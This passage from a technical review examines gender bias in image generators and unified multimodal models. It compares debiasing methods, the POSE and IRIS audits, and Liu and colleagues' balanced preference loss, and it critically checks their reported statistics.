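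With SANER's encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, every prompt that specified a gender still produced it. With Chuang and colleagues' projection, the requested gender appeared in only 58% of the pictures for women and 79% of those for men. SANER therefore solves the problem of lost gender words, but it does less for neutral prompts. For these, the larger gender's share fell from about 86% to 78%, compared with 83% for projection. SANER targets a neutral position in CLIP's embedding space, which again is not the point at which the generator produces women and men equally often.

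### Comparing the methods

The table shows each paper's main result, converted to the average share of the more frequent gender. The papers use different jobs, sample sizes and versions of Stable Diffusion, so only large gaps between their results mean much.

| Method | What it needs in advance | How it balances | Explicit prompts | Larger gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiSteer | 126 pairs of prompts | Picks a gender for each picture | Threshold spares them; about 99% correct | 90% → 55% |
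| SelfDebias | 2,000 unlabelled pictures | Adjusts a batch together | No protection | 72% → 51% (faces) |
| LightFair | Pictures of men and women in each job | Changes the encoder for all pictures | Training term for equal quality | 87% → 65% |
| SANER | Captions and lists of gendered words | Changes the encoder for all pictures | 100% correct | 86% → 78% |
| SAE Debias | Biographies labelled by job and gender | Shifts all pictures of a job alike | 99.9% correct | 85% → 83% |

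EquiSteer and SelfDebias come closest to an even mix. Both push different pictures in different directions, while the other three change the prompt's embedding in the same way for every seed and rely on the seeds to divide evenly. BioPro also makes the same change for every seed, and it reached 68% on FLUX.1-dev even with a strength chosen for each job.

EquiSteer and prompt rewriting are the natural choices for someone who wants a single picture, because they give each gender a known chance of appearing. Rewriting is also the only option for people who use a commercial generator and can't access its internals.

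### What a balanced count misses

The fairness of a method that randomly adds "female" to half of its prompts is limited by the pictures that word produces. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared pictures generated from neutral, masculine and feminine versions of one caption, using the same 1,000 seeds for each. The combinations of objects in the neutral pictures were somewhat more similar to those in the masculine pictures (0.773) than in the feminine ones (0.733). Changing the gender word therefore changes some of the scene as well as the person.

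POSE, the audit by Chakraborty and colleagues, measures such differences in pictures of people at work. It covers four generators and 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%). For each occupation, every generator produced one picture of a man and one of a woman from the same seed. A vision-language model then answered questions about the activity, gaze, expression, posture, framing, clothes, grooming and objects in each picture, without mentioning gender.

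The researchers grouped the phrases from these descriptions into a fixed list of more than 500 concepts per generator. Fixing the list before comparing men with women kept them from selecting concepts because they showed a gap. The model then answered yes or no for every concept in every picture. For an occupation p and a concept k, the gap is

gap(p, k) = share of women with k − share of men with k

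The researchers also measured the gap between women and men in portraits with no occupation and subtracted it from the gap in portraits with one. If women smile 30 percentage points more often than men as doctors and 20 points more often in plain portraits, the occupation accounts for 10 points.

All four generators showed women less often performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often idle or posing. Men were more likely to have the tools of the job. These gaps tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations, including some that mostly women do. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator.

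Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the occupation causes the posture gap, since the gap is absent from plain portraits. For working and posing, the comparison partly guarantees that absence, because a person in a plain portrait has no job to do. The gap in how people hold their heads is better evidence for their conclusion.

The size of the gaps also depends on which model describes the pictures. On a sample from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Gemini described women as performing a task 6 points less often than men, while Claude's descriptions gave a difference of 19 points. The direction of every key gap was the same with both models, but no human annotators checked the results.

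To reduce the gaps, Chakraborty and colleagues average the network's predictions for a man and a woman during the first K steps and then follow the user's prompt:

- steps 1 to K: v = ½ v(man) + ½ v(woman)
- later steps: v = v(requested gender)

In Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), the early steps fix most of the layout, so the man and the woman end up in similar scenes. These are the first 6 of 28 steps on FLUX.1-dev and the first 20 of 50 on Stable Diffusion 2.0. EAM needs no training and uses about 1.2 times the usual computation. The requested gender appeared in 95–100% of the pictures.

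Chakraborty and colleagues' main result is a reduction of 79–97% in a score that combines posture, activity, gaze, framing and objects. But opposite differences can cancel out in this score. Fair Diffusion cut it from 0.42 to 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 2.0, partly by reversing the roles, so that in one pair the woman mops while the man stands idle. When the researchers added up the differences regardless of direction, Fair Diffusion had increased the total by 29%, while EAM had reduced it by 58–72%.

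Some of that improvement came from showing fewer men at work. The share of women performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 points, and the share of men fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points. Differences in expression and clothes shrank by only 13–28%, probably because these details form after the averaging stops. EAM also changed the person's apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs, a serious side effect for anyone trying to balance race as well as gender.

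EAM doesn't affect how many men and women appear, and EquiSteer's tests don't measure what the people in its pictures are doing. EquiSteer makes a neutral prompt behave much like an explicitly gendered one from the first step, so it may well produce equal numbers of men and women but still show the men working and the women posing. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. A generator could pick a gender at random, average the predictions for both genders in the early steps, and then follow the prediction for the chosen gender, but they don't test this combination.

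## Models that both describe and draw

LLaVA-1.5 and FLUX.1 have different developers, training data and designs, any of which could help explain why projection works better on the captioner. Unified multimodal models remove some of these differences, because a single model both answers questions about pictures and makes them. One example is GPT-4o, whose image generation is built into the same model that handles text, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

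### Pictures as tokens

Many unified models draw much as they write. An image tokenizer first computes embeddings for the parts of a picture, as a captioner does. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a fixed list, whose number becomes the token. If the list were (0, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3), an embedding of (1.8, 1.1) would become token 2. VILA-U, one such model, repeats this on the remainder, here (−0.2, 0.1), so several numbers together describe each part more exactly. A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture.

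Given a prompt, the language model picks these tokens one after another until the picture is complete, just as it picks words to write a caption. But a picture shows gender through all the tokens that make up the face, hair and clothes, and none of those tokens means "person".

Unified models vary in how much the two tasks share. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three types. Emu3 and Janus use one network to predict both text and image tokens. BAGEL also uses one network but draws by diffusion, gradually removing noise as ordinary generators do. UniWorld-V1 passes its language model's output to a separate diffusion network, so it is closer to a captioner and a generator joined together. Many models also have separate image encoders for the two tasks because, as *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains, describing a picture depends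 on its meaning, while drawing one requires finer detail.

### Partial alignment

*On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six unified models: VILA-U, TokenFlow, Emu3, Show-o, Janus and Janus-Pro. Each model drew 160 pictures for each of 50 neutral occupation prompts, and a classifier labelled the people in them as male or female. The bias score is the difference between the shares of men and women.

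All six unified models had more gender bias than Stable Diffusion, which scored 0.67. Janus-Pro scored highest, at 0.90, and the other five scored between 0.83 and 0.89. On average, the more common gender made up 95% of Janus-Pro's images and about 84% of Stable Diffusion's.

To test understanding, Liu and colleagues gave each model an empty image and asked, "What is the gender of {occupation}? Answer with options male, female, unknown." They collected 100 answers per prompt and applied the same measure. "Unknown" was the only justified answer. Because the image is empty, the test measures which gender a model associates with the name of a job, not how it describes people in photographs.

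The paper's abstract describes a "partial alignment" in which bias appears minimal in understanding but remains substantial in generation. In the results, however, most of the models showed a "pronounced" bias in their answers too. The main example of partial alignment is Janus, which often declined to name a gender but had a bias of 0.87 in its pictures. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Liu and colleagues claim only that the models show "less bias" in understanding.

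The scoring may also understate the bias of a model that often answers "unknown". Suppose a model answers "unknown" 90 times out of 100 and "male" the other ten. If the "unknown" answers count towards the total, its bias is 0.10, even though it never answered "female". A model with the same leaning would score 1.0 on its pictures, because the classifier has to label everyone male or female.

### Where the skew enters

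To find the source of the bias in VILA-U, Liu and colleagues passed a balanced set of face photographs through its image encoder and trained a linear probe to predict gender from the embeddings. The probe was highly accurate. That would have been a failure in the earlier tests of erasure, but here it means that the encoder keeps men and women distinct, as it should. When prompts named a demographic group, the generated images matched, so the decoder can evidently draw what the tokens specify. They concluded that the encoder and decoder were unlikely to be the source of the bias.

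Next they compared the image tokens that the language model produced for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a firefighter", with those for "a male firefighter" and "a female firefighter". They measured the difference between two token distributions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Suppose the model had only two tokens and used the first 90% of the time for the neutral prompt, 98% for the male prompt and 5% for the female prompt. The divergence would be 0.015 between neutral and male, and 0.43 between neutral and female. In the real test, the neutral prompt was also closer to the gender the model drew most often.

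This supports their conclusion that the skew is in the tokens before the decoder turns them into a picture. But we would expect the same result from any model with a faithful decoder, since a set of pictures that shows mostly men should have tokens like those of other pictures of men. The result also doesn't show whether the language model learned the skew from text or from its training pictures.

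### The balanced preference loss

To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues retrained VILA-U on synthetic pictures. They had FLUX.1-dev draw people from explicit prompts such as "a photo of a male nurse", then paired the pictures with neutral versions of the prompts. VILA-U first learned to produce these pictures in the ordinary way. A second stage added the balanced preference loss, which compares the odds of a picture of a man, yₘ, with those of a picture of a woman, y_f:

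odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

OR = odds(yₘ) / odds(y_f)

loss = log[1 + (σ(log OR) − ½)²]

Here σ(log OR) equals OR / (1 + OR). If the two pictures are equally likely, OR is 1, σ is ½ and the loss is zero. If the odds of the man's picture are nine times those of the woman's, σ is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.15. The loss is the same if the woman's picture is favoured by as much. Ordinary preference training teaches a model to favour one response over another, whereas this loss penalises a preference in either direction.

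| Change to VILA-U | Gender bias | Larger gender's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Prompt asks for diversity | 0.56 | 78% |
| Training from picture to text | 0.83 | 91.5% |
| Training from text to picture | 0.27 | 63.5% |
| Balanced preference loss added | 0.25 | 62.5% |

The full method cut gender bias by 71.91%, from 0.89 to 0.25. Nearly all of that reduction came from ordinary training on balanced pictures, which alone lowered the bias to 0.27. The new loss may have helped more with quality, since the Inception Score was 2.10 with it and 1.85 without. Another quality measure, CLIP-IQA, fell from 0.84 to 0.77 with or without the new loss.

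The loss compares particular pictures and doesn't measure how often the model draws each gender. So VILA-U could assign equal likelihood to two FLUX.1 pictures and still draw mostly men when it generates its own.

The third row of the table is more relevant to the comparison with captioners. It shows the result of training VILA-U in the opposite direction, to give the demographic labels for each synthetic picture. This training on balanced examples barely reduced the skew in the pictures VILA-U generated, whereas training it to draw from the same examples had a large effect.

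### IRIS and the generation gap

In March 2026, *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the IRIS benchmark to test both tasks on more models. It compared seven unified models with five specialists, three that only generate pictures and two that only answer questions about them. The pictures covered 52 occupations, a category that in IRIS includes students and skateboarders. Each generator drew 160 pictures per occupation from a neutral prompt. The table shows gender bias on the same scale as before.

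| Model | Type | Gender bias | Larger gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | Specialist | 0.58 | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Specialist | 0.59 | 79% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Specialist | 0.74 | 87% |
| Bagel | Unified | 0.75 | 87% |
| Show-o | Unified | 0.80 | 90% |
| UniWorld-V1 | Unified | 0.81 | 90% |
| Janus-Pro | Unified | 0.89 | 94% |
| Harmon | Unified | 0.90 | 95% |
| VILA-U | Unified | 0.94 | 97% |
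| BLIP3-o | Unified | 0.98 | 99% |

Zhao and colleagues use "generation gap" to mean the difference in bias between unified and specialist image generators, not between drawing and describing. The gap varies by model, as Bagel is hardly more skewed than FLUX.1-dev, while BLIP3-o draws almost everyone in a given occupation as the same gender. Drawing token by token can't fully explain the gap, because LlamaGen also does this and has the lowest bias in the table.

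IRIS's headline scores make the gap look much larger. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 273 for fairness in generation and Bagel scores 83. Each score is 58,000 × exp(−3M), where M combines disparities in gender, age and skin tone. M is 1.79 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 2.18 for Bagel.

The understanding tests don't measure whether a model avoids guessing someone's gender. In one, the model sees a person and has to answer, "What is the occupation of the person in the image?" It does well if it is about equally accurate for different groups, and the unified models' gaps were only about 2 to 7 percentage points for single attributes. In another, the model gets a blank image and a description of a person, and has to choose the most likely of several occupations. A third does include a question about gender, but accepts only "male" or "female" as an answer. IRIS therefore can't confirm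 partial alignment in Liu and colleagues' sense.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between how closely a model's pictures match labour statistics and how evenly it recognises occupations across groups. This does not establish that a model that is fair in one task tends to be fair in the other, because the two measures capture different qualities. With seven models, chance would also produce a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five. If we instead use the published deviations to compare even representation in pictures with even recognition, the correlation is only 0.04.

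IRIS also tested explicit prompts that went against each model's stereotypes, such as a male gymnast for a model that normally draws female ones. BLIP3-o produced the requested age, gender and skin tone only 7 points less often for these prompts than for stereotypical ones, while FLUX.1-dev's success rate fell by 48 points. A model whose default images are extremely skewed may therefore still respond well to a named gender, which helps anyone who balances images by rewriting prompts.

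### The proposed bottleneck

BLIP3-o did fairly well in understanding and had the worst bias in generation, so Zhao and colleagues examined the connection between its language model and its diffusion network. This is a projection layer, which converts embeddings into a form that the second network can use and has nothing to do with the projection that removes gender. They compared three prompts before and after the layer:

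R = distance("a doctor", "a female doctor") / distance("a doctor", "a male doctor")

For doctors, R rose from 1.07 to 1.49, so the layer moved the neutral prompt relatively closer to the male one. R rose for all ten occupations tested, by 39% on average. The occupations included electricians, machinists and drummers, but no nurses or hairdressers, so a general lean towards men could explain the result just as well as job stereotypes.

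Zhao and colleagues also call BLIP3-o's language model a "lazy commander", because different wordings of a request gave embeddings with similarities of about 0.94 to 0.98. This criticism seems weak, since "a male doctor" and "a man who is a doctor" ought to give similar embeddings. Their evidence about the layer is better, but they didn't correct the layer and generate new pictures, so we don't know how much of the skew it causes.

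The location of the bottleneck varies between models. In Harmon, the connecting layer seemed to reduce bias, but the image decoder then amplified it within its first ten steps. An early step that makes the figure look male can influence all the later steps. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary generators.

### Missing option or missing training

There are two main explanations for why a model like Janus might handle gender differently in text and in pictures. One is that pictures have almost no equivalent of the answer "unknown". The other is that developers have trained models not to guess gender in text but haven't trained them similarly for pictures.

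The outputs available to a model affect how its bias shows up, as the scoring example illustrates. But the option of answering "unknown" isn't enough to prevent bias, because all six of Liu and colleagues' models had it and most still favoured one gender. A severe skew isn't inevitable without that option either, since training on balanced pictures removed most of VILA-U's skew. Contreras similarly attributes the differences between commercial systems to design choices.

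There is better evidence that changes to a model's text answers often don't carry over to its pictures. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in three unified models. For example, they edited a model to describe apples as blue, then asked it to draw an apple without mentioning a colour. In the most successful combination of model and method, 76.3% of the edits worked in text but only 18.5% appeared in pictures. The output space can't explain this gap, because the model had a definite answer to give in both tasks.

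Some of the gap arose because the edits often failed even in text if the wording changed. The success rate of one model, Ovis-U1, rose from 9.7% to 28.3% when it wrote out the relevant fact before drawing the picture. Facts about apples are also very different from gender stereotypes, but the experiment shows that two tasks can share a language model without sharing everything it has learned. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) also finds uneven performance across the two tasks in general abilities, so the failure to transfer may have little to do with fairness training in particular.

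Text can also introduce gender into a picture. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found more demographic bias in four generators that use language models to process prompts than in four that don't. When they decoded the language models' internal representations of neutral prompts back into text, gendered words often appeared. Far fewer appeared when they removed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. So the language model had sometimes filled in a gender before any drawing began, even where neutral words were available.

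The decoded text agreed with the finished pictures in 64% of cases, which is weak evidence that one determines the other. If each were independently male 80% of the time, they would agree on gender in 68% of cases. Changing the instructions provides more convincing evidence. Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, reduced bias in the pictures by having the language model write new instructions for each prompt, with warnings against likely stereotypes.

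The two explanations are compatible. We don't know whether fairness training made Janus cautious in text, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare versions from before and after such training. Its caution might come from its training captions.

A more decisive test would ask one unified model about the same occupations in text, with and without the option of "unknown", and compare its answers with its pictures. If the answers without that option were as skewed as the pictures for each job, the missing option would explain most of the difference. If those answers were balanced and the pictures weren't, the cause would have to be how the model learned to draw. Marin-Llobet and colleagues got heavily male answers when they removed the option, which favours the first explanation, but they tested models that only describe. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tried projection on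 a unified model. Researchers could remove the same gender direction from such a model's shared language model and measure the effect on both captions and pictures.
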